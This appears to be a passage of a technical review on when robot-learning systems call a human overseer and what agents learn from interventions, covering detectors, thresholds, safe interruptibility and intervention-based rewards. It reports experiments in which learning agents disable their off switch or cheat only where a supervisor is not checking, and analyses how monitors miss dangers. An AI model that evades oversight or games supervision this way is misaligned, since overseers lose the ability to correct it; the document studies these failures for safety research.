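*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which calls the expert when it predicts that the robot and the expert would disagree. A classifier uses the features that the driving network extracts from the camera image to estimate, without asking the expert, whether the robot's steering angle would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. In a racing simulator, a policy trained by imitation alone drove perfectly with this trigger. The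 expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic.

The expert was a computer program, though, which knew the exact positions of the other cars and could take over instantly. In one other run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict disagreement a second ahead and saw a similar trend, but a second gives a person who is busy with something else very little time to take over. Their measure of disagreement also ignored the brake, so a car heading for a stationary vehicle would count as safe if the expert would have braked but steered the same way.

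Disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger in any case. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, pointed out that a single limit is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. The delivery robot can stray 20 centimetres from a careful driver's line in the middle of the lobby, but not along the edge of the stairs. Their rule lets the robot act only if

$$\lVert \bar a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2_{\text{robot}} \le \chi$$

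where $\bar a_{\text{robot}}$ is the average action of an ensemble of policies, $\sigma^2_{\text{robot}}$ is the variance of their actions, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are the two limits.

The variance condition relies on the stated assumption that experts avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are likely to be closer to failure. This holds for the open floor hatch but not for a staircase that the driver passes on every delivery. Near the staircase, the other condition has to catch the error, and someone would have to supply the expert's actual action at every step where the ensemble is confident. Only the variance condition could therefore be used to call a person who is doing something else.

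*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed how the robot gets control back. SafeDAgger uses its classifier both to call the supervisor and to return control, so the robot may regain control after one step and lose it again at the next. LazyDAgger uses the classifier only to call the supervisor. While the supervisor is steering, the program compares their actual actions with the robot's proposed ones, and it returns control when the difference falls below a stricter limit. Engineers call such a gap between two thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

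Across three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average, and the robot performed just as well. However, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the supervisor's commands so that the training data will cover more states. This is reasonable in a simulator, but it could be dangerous where a small error can make a real robot fall, such as at the top of a staircase.

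### ThriftyDAgger's two scores and its budget

Later the same year, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined novelty with an estimate of risk. The novelty score is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies, as in EnsembleDAgger. The risk score is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_G(s,a)$$

where $\hat Q_G$ is a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. In state $s_t$, where the robot proposes the action $\pi_r(s_t)$, it calls the supervisor if

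$$\text{Novelty}(s_t) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}\big(s_t,\pi_r(s_t)\big) > \beta_h$$

and it takes control back when

$$\lVert \pi_r(s_t) - \pi_h(s_t) \rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Risk}\big(s_t,\pi_r(s_t)\big) < \beta_r$$

where $\pi_h(s_t)$ is the supervisor's action. Either score is enough for a call, but both conditions must hold before the supervisor can leave. The risk limit for the return, $\beta_r$, is lower than $\beta_h$, which again prevents rapid switching.

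The risk score is meant to detect bottlenecks, which are familiar states that need precision, such as when a robot arm lowers a ring over a peg. But "risk" here means the risk of failing the task, not of doing harm. A delivery robot stuck in a corner has a high risk score even though it endangers nobody. The shortcut past the stairs, which ends in a fall once in 2,000 trips, would add only 0.0005 to the score.

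Discounting also makes distant goals look risky. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to reach its goal in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for one certain to reach it in 10.

The supervisor chooses a budget $\alpha_h$, the share of steps at which they are willing to receive a call. The program then sets the thresholds $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ at the $(1-\alpha_h)$ quantile of the scores in the states the robot has visited. With a budget of 1%, a state causes a call if its novelty or its risk is among the highest 1%. The thresholds for returning control to the robot are $\beta_r$, the median risk, and $\delta_r$, the average difference between the robot's and the supervisor's actions in states the supervisor has visited. Because either score can cause a call, the total can exceed the budget. In the peg task, novelty caused calls at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%,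 together almost twice the 1% budget.

The table gives simulation results for that task. After training, the researchers tested each policy 100 times alone and 20 times with a supervisor available. The last column covers only successful training episodes.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Supervisor's actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% | 13.2 |
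| HG-DAgger | 57% | 100% | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 100% | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 60% | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 90% | 7.8 |

Removing either score made the results clearly worse. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret, because ThriftyDAgger received about twice as much human steering and may have benefited from the extra data as well as from better timing. The two methods were closer when a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs. ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, and both succeeded every time with human help.

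The budget helps plan a supervisor's working day, but it is a poor way to set a safety threshold because it depends on how many calls the supervisor can take, not on how many states are dangerous. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators may be available, but the staircase is just as dangerous then.

### Choosing the threshold from a tolerated miss rate

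*Conformal calibration* starts instead from the error rate that the designer will tolerate. Suppose that a person has confirmed $n$ dangerous episodes and that the detector has given each a score. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, $z_{(1)} \le z_{(2)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, and raise the alarm whenever a new score reaches $z_{(k)}$. If the next dangerous episode is of the same sort as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Only $k$ of those places lie below $z_{(k)}$, so

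$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The delivery robot had thirty stops with a wheel over the top step. If the designer sets the threshold at the lowest of those thirty scores, $k$ is 1 and the probability of missing the next such episode is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%. A limit of 1% requires 99 confirmed episodes, a limit of one in 10,000 requires 9,999, and no finite number brings the limit to zero.

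The same calculation can use the scores of harmless episodes to limit the rate of false alarms. Harmless episodes are much easier to collect, but a threshold set this way does not limit the rate of misses.

The method works with any score, whatever the shape of its distribution, but it does not improve the detector. If dangerous and harmless episodes get similar scores, a threshold that catches 99% of the dangerous ones will also flag nearly all the harmless ones.

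The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the old episodes and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Training a robot can break this assumption. For example, it fails if thirty consecutive frames of one near-fall are counted as thirty separate episodes. An agent that keeps learning also reaches different states over time, and in Road Runner the learning process itself drove the agent towards the Blocker's errors. The guarantee does not cover kinds of danger missing from the calibration set, such as the floor hatch. Even when the assumption holds, the miss rate is an average over all dangerous episodes, so a detector could meet a 1% limit and still miss every hatch if hatches are rare enough.

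ThriftyDAgger also uses quantiles, but it computes them from all the states the robot has visited, dangerous or not. Hoque and colleagues do not claim a conformal guarantee.

### How many alarms are real

A detector with a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 1% can still raise mostly false alarms if dangerous steps are rare. Suppose the delivery robot trains for one million steps, of which 100 are dangerous. The detector will catch 99 of these and miss one. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless steps, which adds 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 102 will be real.

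If the detector still catches 99 dangerous steps, half the alarms will be real when there are also 99 false ones. The false-positive rate $f$ must then satisfy

$$999{,}900\, f = 99, \qquad f \approx 0.000099$$

or about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before. At five actions per second, a million steps take 55.6 hours, which gives the average time between alarms.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between alarms |
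|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 20 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3 minutes |
| 0.0099% | 99 | 50% | 17 minutes |

At the highest rate, the overseer might as well watch the robot continuously. The real number of interruptions would probably be lower, because flagged steps tend to come in runs and one call can cover a run. But in the table, the number of catches stays fixed as false alarms fall. With a given detector, the designer can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which lets more dangerous steps through. Achieving both a high catch rate and a very low false-positive rate requires a better detector.

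The same arithmetic applies when a budget sets how often to call the human. If 100 of a million steps are dangerous, a trigger that flags 1% of steps flags 10,000, and at least 9,900 of them are safe. Those extra calls can still be useful in ThriftyDAgger, because they collect training data in states where the robot needs practice, but they serve no purpose if the trigger is meant only for safety.

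### When nobody is watching between calls

If the overseer looks at the robot only when called, the single missed step in the example matters more than the 9,999 false alarms, because they cannot stop an action they do not see. Even one catastrophe is too many, so if the overseer is the only protection, the trigger must call them for every danger in time for them to act. Saunders and colleagues set the same standard for new kinds of catastrophe.

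A person who watches throughout can catch dangers that the detector misses. If the detector is expected to miss one danger, and the person overlooks one in twenty independently of the detector, the expected number that get past both is 0.05. If the person only responds when the detector calls, the expected number remains 1.

A detector that catches 99% of dangerous steps falls far short of this standard. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 100 dangerous steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to catch about 99.99% of them. Conformal calibration would need about 10,000 confirmed dangerous episodes to support such a figure, and collecting those with a real robot near a staircase would be too dangerous.

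The argument is a little too strict, because missing one dangerous time step need not lead to a catastrophe. The agent may choose a safe action anyway. A robot approaching stairs also passes through several dangerous time steps before its last chance to brake, and an alarm at any of them would be enough. With five such steps and independent misses of 1%, the detector would miss all of them once in ten billion approaches. But consecutive camera pictures are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the first will often miss the rest, and the chance of missing all five could be close to 1%. The trigger can miss individual steps as long as it raises an alarm in time on every approach, so it has to be tested on whole approaches.

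### Holding an action until someone can judge it

One reply is that the overseer need not be quick or even present, because the program could hold back every suspect action and leave the robot where it is until a person can judge the action. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque et al.) assumes that the robot can pause its task while it waits for the supervisor.

Holding the robot solves the problem of reaction time and lets the designer choose a much lower threshold, since a false alarm causes a delay rather than a sudden interruption. But if each of the 10,098 alarms in the example held the robot for 20 seconds, the delays would add 56 hours to the training and roughly double its length.

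Holding actions back doesn't help with the missed step, because the program holds back only what the trigger flags, and an action with a low score still reaches the wheels. The program could hold back every action, but then a person would have to approve all one million of them, and the trigger would have no purpose. So the reply weakens the case against false positives but not the case against false negatives.

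It also works only in environments where waiting is safe and the situation does not change so much that the answer is out of date when it arrives.

| Environment | What happens during the wait | Is waiting possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Video game or simulator | The program pauses everything | Yes, for as long as necessary |
| Robot standing at the top of the stairs | It stands still while people walk past | Usually, but someone must check again before it moves |
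| Robot driving towards the stairs at 1.5 metres per second | It needs 0.75 metres to stop | Only if the trigger acts before the braking distance |
| Robot arm pressing on a part | It keeps pressing or has to let go | Only if one of the two does no damage |
| Car on a motorway | Traffic approaches from behind | No, since stopping in the lane is dangerous |

The delivery robot could wait in most of the building. But if the overseer takes a minute to approve "forward", someone may have stepped in front of the robot by then, so the approval should expire whenever the scene changes. In the motorway case, the system needs a safe action it can take without a person, such as slowing down within the lane or steering to the hard shoulder.

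### Triggers that respond to stalled progress

Two systems from 2026 considerably reduced human steering by watching for something other than danger. In *UniIntervene*, published in June, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the human work in HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system in which an operator watches the robot and corrects it by hand. They argue that the main source of this work is "rollouts that are not unsafe yet fail to progress", such as those in which a robot arm keeps nudging a memory module against the edge of its slot.

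UniIntervene estimates the robot's progress as a value $V_t$, which should rise from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. One low value proves little, because the estimate often dips briefly when the robot touches or regrasps an object. The trigger therefore adds up recent shortfalls in progress:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big), \qquad \Delta V_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

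Here $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step, set at 0.005. The sum covers the last $K = 8$ steps, and $\gamma_r = 0.9$ gives older steps less weight. The factor $1 - V_t$ reduces the score as the robot nears completion. A network learns to predict $R_t$, a logistic function maps the prediction to a number between 0 and 1, and the system intervenes when that number is at least 0.5. The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, so the system in effect intervenes when recent progress averages no more than $\epsilon$ per step.

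Suppose the delivery robot waits for a colleague to pass, and its estimated progress stays at 0.4 for eight steps. Then $R_t$ is 0.017 and the converted score is 0.504, so the system intervenes even though the pause is harmless. Now suppose the robot takes the dangerous short cut past the stairs, and its progress rises by 0.01 per step to reach 0.4. Then $R_t$ is −0.017 and the score is 0.496, so the system does not intervene.

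UniIntervene also normally intervenes without involving a person. The system searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation, picks a later, high-value state from that episode, and uses a recovery policy to steer the robot towards a state like it. A person still has to notice unsafe or unfamiliar situations and take over, which Deng and colleagues list as a limitation.

In five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a tube and folding a towel, a system that called for a person when progress stalled needed human control for an average of 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL. Its average success rate after training was also higher, at 88% compared with 81%. A system that tried to predict failures instead needed human control for 24.6% of steps and reached a 77% success rate.

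The October system, *UniIntervene++*, learns a scheduler that decides what controls the robot at each decision point. It chooses among the robot's current policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that builds a plan from scripted movements and the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler estimates the long-term reward from each choice, where the reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either form of assistance and for taking a long time. The reward has no separate term for danger, and the scheduler cannot choose to call a person.

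The system regularly makes the policy act alone for a while, because a scheduler that always chose assistance would have no measure of how good the policy had become. The policy passes this test if it advances far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The next test is longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure or a large deviation. This is a sensible way to measure competence, but the robot sometimes acts without automated help when the scheduler would have provided it.

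People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL in the same paper, but some form of intervention, human or automated, was in progress for 56.04% of steps. Much of the benefit seems to come from the scripted program. Without it, the final policies failed every trial in both tasks used to test the system's parts. Replacing the learned scheduler with fixed probabilities reduced success much less, from 88% to 75% in a ring-transfer task and from 85% to 80% in towel folding.

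The human-control rates in the June and October papers are not comparable because two of the five tasks differ. For tube insertion and whiteboard wiping, which appear in both, the October paper reports the same UniIntervene rates as the June paper (15.8% and 10.9%) but higher rates for HIL-SERL. The October UniIntervene rates may come from the June measurements and the HIL-SERL rates from new ones, which would weaken the October paper's comparison between the two versions of UniIntervene.

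Most human takeovers under UniIntervene++ happened early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states and the operator had to notice the danger without help. The 0.77% includes only the steps at which a person steered, not the time they spent watching.

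## What the agent learns from being stopped

Every intervention also enters the agent's training data, where it can mislead the agent. When the overseer replaces an action, the agent receives a reward and a next state that its own choice did not cause. What it learns from them depends on whether the learning program records the agent's action or the overseer's.

### Credit for a replaced action

Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of the stairs and has two possible actions. "Turn" takes it back down the corridor and earns 5 points, while "forward" would lose it 1,000. The overseer replaces every "forward" with "turn". When that happens, the program can credit the 5 points to "forward", which the robot proposed, or to "turn", which it carried out, or it can credit neither and delete the step.

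| Credit goes to | Learned value of "turn" | Learned value of "forward" | Choice after the overseer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 5 | 5 | Either one |
| The executed action | 5 | Its starting value | "Forward" if the starting value was above 5 |
| Neither | 5, once the robot has proposed it | Its starting value | "Forward" if the starting value was above 5 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 50 in place of the reward | 5 | −50 | "Turn" |

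Crediting the proposed action is the worst choice here, because the robot learns that driving towards the stairs is as good as turning round. Crediting the executed action is accurate, since "turn" did earn the 5 points, but it teaches the robot nothing about "forward". A neural network will then tend to value "forward" at the stairs much as it does in similar places, and "forward" is a good action almost everywhere else in the building.

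Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. If the overseer stops the robot on nine of ten trips past the stairs and the program deletes those nine, the record keeps only the trip that needed no intervention, which makes the route look safe.

Saunders et al. and Abel et al. chose to use a penalty, as in the last row. It gives the right preference, although the designer set the value of −50. The true figure of −1,000 appears nowhere in the table because the robot never falls.

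### When the agent should ignore an interruption

Some interruptions are unrelated to the task, and the agent should learn nothing from them. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work drops to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside even though the outdoor work matters more. An agent that loses reward through interruptions may also learn to disable the button that stops it.

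Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, and not as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy imposed during an interruption, such as standing still, the agent acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

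Here $I(s)$ measures the need for an interruption in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal in the long run if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that $\theta_t$ has to rise towards 1 because the agent should respond to interruptions. The limit has to start lower so that the agent can explore.

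Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step they move it towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best-rated action will come next, whatever the robot then does. Sarsa uses the action $a_{t+1}$ that the robot actually takes, including a forced one. Suppose a warehouse shift ends after one job and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going outside earns nothing in itself but leads to a reward of 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain. Its value is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under Q-learning and, on average, $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ under Sarsa. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot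 stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

The conditions of the Q-learning proof make it a poor fit for catastrophes. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that the overseer wants to stop. In one schedule that satisfies the second condition, the exploration rate on the $n$-th visit to a state is $c/\sqrt n$ and the limit on interruptions is $1-c'/\sqrt n$. With both constants set to 1 and four actions to choose from, the robot executes any given action on that visit with a probability of at least $1/(4n)$. Over 10,000 visits to the top of the stairs, the expected number of falls is therefore at least

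$$\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\frac1n \approx 2.4$$

even if the overseer tries to stop every one and somebody replaces the robot each time. Smaller constants reduce the number, but it still grows without limit as the visits continue. This is acceptable in the rain, where a missed interruption means a wet robot, but not at a staircase.

### Algorithms that ignore, avoid or exploit the overseer

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of override. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the usual model, $\mathcal P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment when the agent has policy $\pi$ in state $s$. Because this function depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who checks what the agent would do in other situations before letting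 it act. The learning program records the executed action. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph in which the agent's decision can depend on the state but not on the modification.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy*. Langlois and Everitt found a counterexample in Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but ignores the overseer as Q-learning does, because its learning target uses the next action that the agent's policy would have chosen. The difference therefore depends on whether the learning target contains the overseer's effect.

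They compared both algorithms with ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, and with an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that get the most reward. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, though in one episode in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. A flaw in the reward function lets the agent gain 1 extra point by cheating. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

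| Algorithm | Chosen version | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, task aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, task aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Cheats undetected | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten swaps. An agent that chose reality and never cheated would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour shown.

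Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa keep trying to cheat because their learning targets don't account for the supervisor's interventions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions in later steps but not the current one, so it avoids the place where the supervisor acts but still cheats when it gets there. The evolution strategy is the most successful, but it is also the most worrying because it behaves well only where the supervisor is looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

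An algorithm that learns nothing from an overseer's changes to its actions also learns nothing from harmful changes with other causes, unless the designer treats the two differently. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. In the whisky case, for example, the designer could record each action as it was before modification, so that the random results count against drinking.

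### A penalty for being stopped

An interruption at the stairs carries information about the task, unlike one in the rain, so robot-learning systems usually try to learn from it. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) proposes using takeovers both as demonstrations and as a source of reward, but includes no experiments.

RLIF, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, uses only the fact that the overseer stepped in. The reward is −1 at a step where an intervention begins and 0 everywhere else, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest. The learning target for a step is

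$$y_t = -e_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the overseer intervenes and 0 otherwise. This is in effect the safety critic from earlier, with interventions in place of catastrophes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that is certain to lead to an intervention ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. The agent can thus learn to keep away from the stairs without ever having fallen down them.

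Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what this signal leaves out. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the overseer intervenes, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The intervention rate is then

$$\mathcal I(d^\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible distributions $d^\pi$ form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Because the intervention rate is linear in $d^\pi$, the distributions with the lowest rate form one face of it. If the overseer objects to every departure from the best action, this face is a single point, and avoiding interventions amounts to solving the task. The face is large if the overseer objects only to "forward" at the top of the stairs, since it then includes both a robot that delivers every parcel and one that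 never leaves the mailroom.

The same thing happened in the game Lunar Lander. A simulated overseer stopped the spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues corrected this with a method called RIFT, which starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitation. It maximises

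$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old one's and $\omega$ is a small weight. Among the policies that avoid interventions, the agent therefore prefers those that resemble $\pi_0$.

In one set of tests, the overseer stepped in when the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount. Without the overseer, RLIF then landed successfully in 62% of episodes and RIFT in 99%. When each intervention came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. A late intervention penalizes the wrong action, and RLIF has no other information to learn from.

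However, RIFT depends on a useful starting policy. A starting policy trained only to avoid interventions succeeded in nearly half the episodes, and RIFT hardly improved it. The overseers in these experiments were all programs.

Even without a penalty, the way a program records a stop can change what the agent learns. When the program marked each intervention as the end of the episode, the agent lost all later reward, so it learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues therefore stop collecting data at an intervention but still include the value of the next state in the target, as in the equation for $y_t$.

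### Learning from the overseer's corrections

An overseer who takes the controls also shows what to do instead. HIL-SERL, the system in which an operator corrects a robot arm by hand, uses these corrections mainly as training data for its value estimates, according to Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*. The program keeps takeovers in a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that the agent can learn from repeatedly. Mo and colleagues use an update of this kind as the base of their own system. Leaving aside a term that encourages varied actions, the target is

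$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a'), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})$$

The update changes the value of the executed action and takes the next action $a'$ from the agent's own policy, as in Virtual Sarsa. The estimate therefore describes how the agent would do without further help, which is what a designer wants to know. But the update doesn't penalize the action that the overseer rejected, so if the robot never drives over the edge, its value for doing so is still a guess.

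Proxy values supply that mark. HACO, from 2022, learns values from interventions and does without any reward from the environment. PVP, which followed in 2023, gives the two competing actions fixed values. As Peng and colleagues restate the rule, the program minimises

$$J^Q = \mathbb E\Big[\big|Q(s,a_h)-B\big|^2 + \big|Q(s,a_n)+B\big|^2\Big]$$

over the steps where the human intervened. Here $a_h$ is the human's action, $a_n$ is the agent's rejected action and $B$ is a constant, usually 1. At the stairs, "turn" gets +1 and "forward" gets −1, although nobody has seen what "forward" would do. A second term spreads these values to other steps:

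$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb E\Big[\big|Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big|^2\Big]$$

This second term also rewards the step that brought the robot to the edge. That step leads to a state whose best action, "turn", is worth +1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it inherits a value of 0.99. In a simple table of values, the rule would teach the robot how to leave the edge but give it little reason to keep away, whereas RLIF's penalty also lowers the value of the steps that lead there. Peng and colleagues add a term that makes the agent imitate the human's actions, which may help in practice, but it too applies only where the human took over. The fixed values are also the same for a nudge in the corridor and a rescue at the stairs, and the method assumes that the human is always right. Two other methods, GAINS and Q-OIL, allow for overseers who make mistakes.

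OHP-RL interprets an intervention as a preference for the human's action $a_p$ over the rejected action $a_w$. Mo and colleagues add the following loss to the agent's ordinary learning from reward:

$$L = \mathbb E\Big[\beta(s)\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde a$ is the agent's present action. Suppose the robot proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second and the overseer reduces it to 0.5. Leaving out $\beta$, the loss for 1.5 is $1-0=1$. For 0.5 it is $0-1=-1$, and for a complete stop it is $0.5-1.5=-1$ as well. The correction therefore says which way to go and at least how far, and the task reward can settle the rest.

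The *gate* $\beta(s)$ decides how much the preference counts. In states where the human intervened, its target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}} = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the preference loses weight once the agent's own action has become as good as the human's. In other states, training pushes the gate towards zero. When the task was to press a bell from above, the gate was highest near the bell, where a sideways approach could knock it over. A constant gate of 0.5 reduced the success rate from 100% to 76%, and learning from preferences without the task reward reduced it to 34%. But the gate cannot close completely. A successful episode earns a total of 1, so the two estimates should differ by at most about 1, and the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73 even when the human's action was clearly worse.

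A takeover also prevents the robot from visiting the states where the lesson matters most. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL, 2025) addresses this by predicting where the robot would have gone next and applying the overseer's preference there too. If the overseer turns the robot round 2.4 metres from the stairs, PPL can also record a preference for "turn" at the predicted positions 2.1 and 1.8 metres away. This works only where the overseer would still give the same command. A preference for "slow down" at 2.4 metres would be wrong at 0.8 metres, where the robot has to stop.

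### After the overseer leaves

The main worry about this protection is that the agent never learns what it was protected from and fails once the person has gone. The strongest evidence comes from the experiment by Langlois and Everitt, in which every algorithm produced a policy that cheats in the real task and would succeed in cheating if the supervisor stopped checking. After ten million training steps, the Q-learning agent had learned nothing from being caught. Safe interruptibility does not solve this problem, since it requires the agent to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. That is desirable only if the reward function is right, which Orseau and Armstrong assume, and if the agent has learned how harmful the forbidden actions are.

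A penalty helps, but the penalised Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues still caused occasional catastrophes once nobody blocked them. The learning-rate test in Pong suggested that continued training was one cause. The agent is also penalised only for what the overseer objects to. Pronovost and colleagues report that when the overseer in Lunar Lander reacted only to horizontal motion, the RIFT agents that failed did so by crashing into the ground.

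The evidence on ordinary competence is more encouraging. Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm with six methods and tested it without human intervention. One method, SILRI, trains a second policy to imitate the interventions and keeps the agent close to that policy. Another is PVP, which they modified for tasks with rare rewards.

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
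|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP (modified) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Four of the six methods trained a policy that could press the bell almost every time. The methods differed much more on the two harder tasks, though OHP-RL's lead over SILRI on the sandbag task is negligible. HACO's failure suggests that interventions substitute poorly for the task reward when reward is rare.

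HIL-SERL's 16% with the sandbag does not by itself show dependence on the overseer, because the policy may have been bad at the task. Hoque and colleagues' peg task gives a better comparison, since the same HG-DAgger policy succeeded 57% of the time without help and 100% with it. That difference shows how much the help improved performance, but not whether protection during training caused the weakness. Testing this would require a comparable agent trained without protection, which on a real robot means accepting the damage.

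An overseer can also leave an agent better prepared by letting it get into difficulty and then showing it how to recover. Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to follow a walking person, then tested it without an overseer. When the person turned sharply, which had never happened in training, the robot kept up in all 20 trials. A policy trained by imitation on a similar amount of human data failed in all 20. Its demonstrations hardly ever showed the person disappearing from view, whereas the robot that kept up had lost sight of people during training and been corrected. With the wheeled delivery robot, the policy trained with corrections handled sudden stops successfully in 85% of trials, compared with 45% for the imitation policy.

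The overseer's actions after taking over also affect what the agent learns. In the sandbag task, Mo and colleagues tested sending the robot to a safe region at every intervention, instead of back towards the path it should have followed. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. An overseer at the stairs who always drives the robot back to the mailroom keeps it safe but gives it little practice at passing the stairs.

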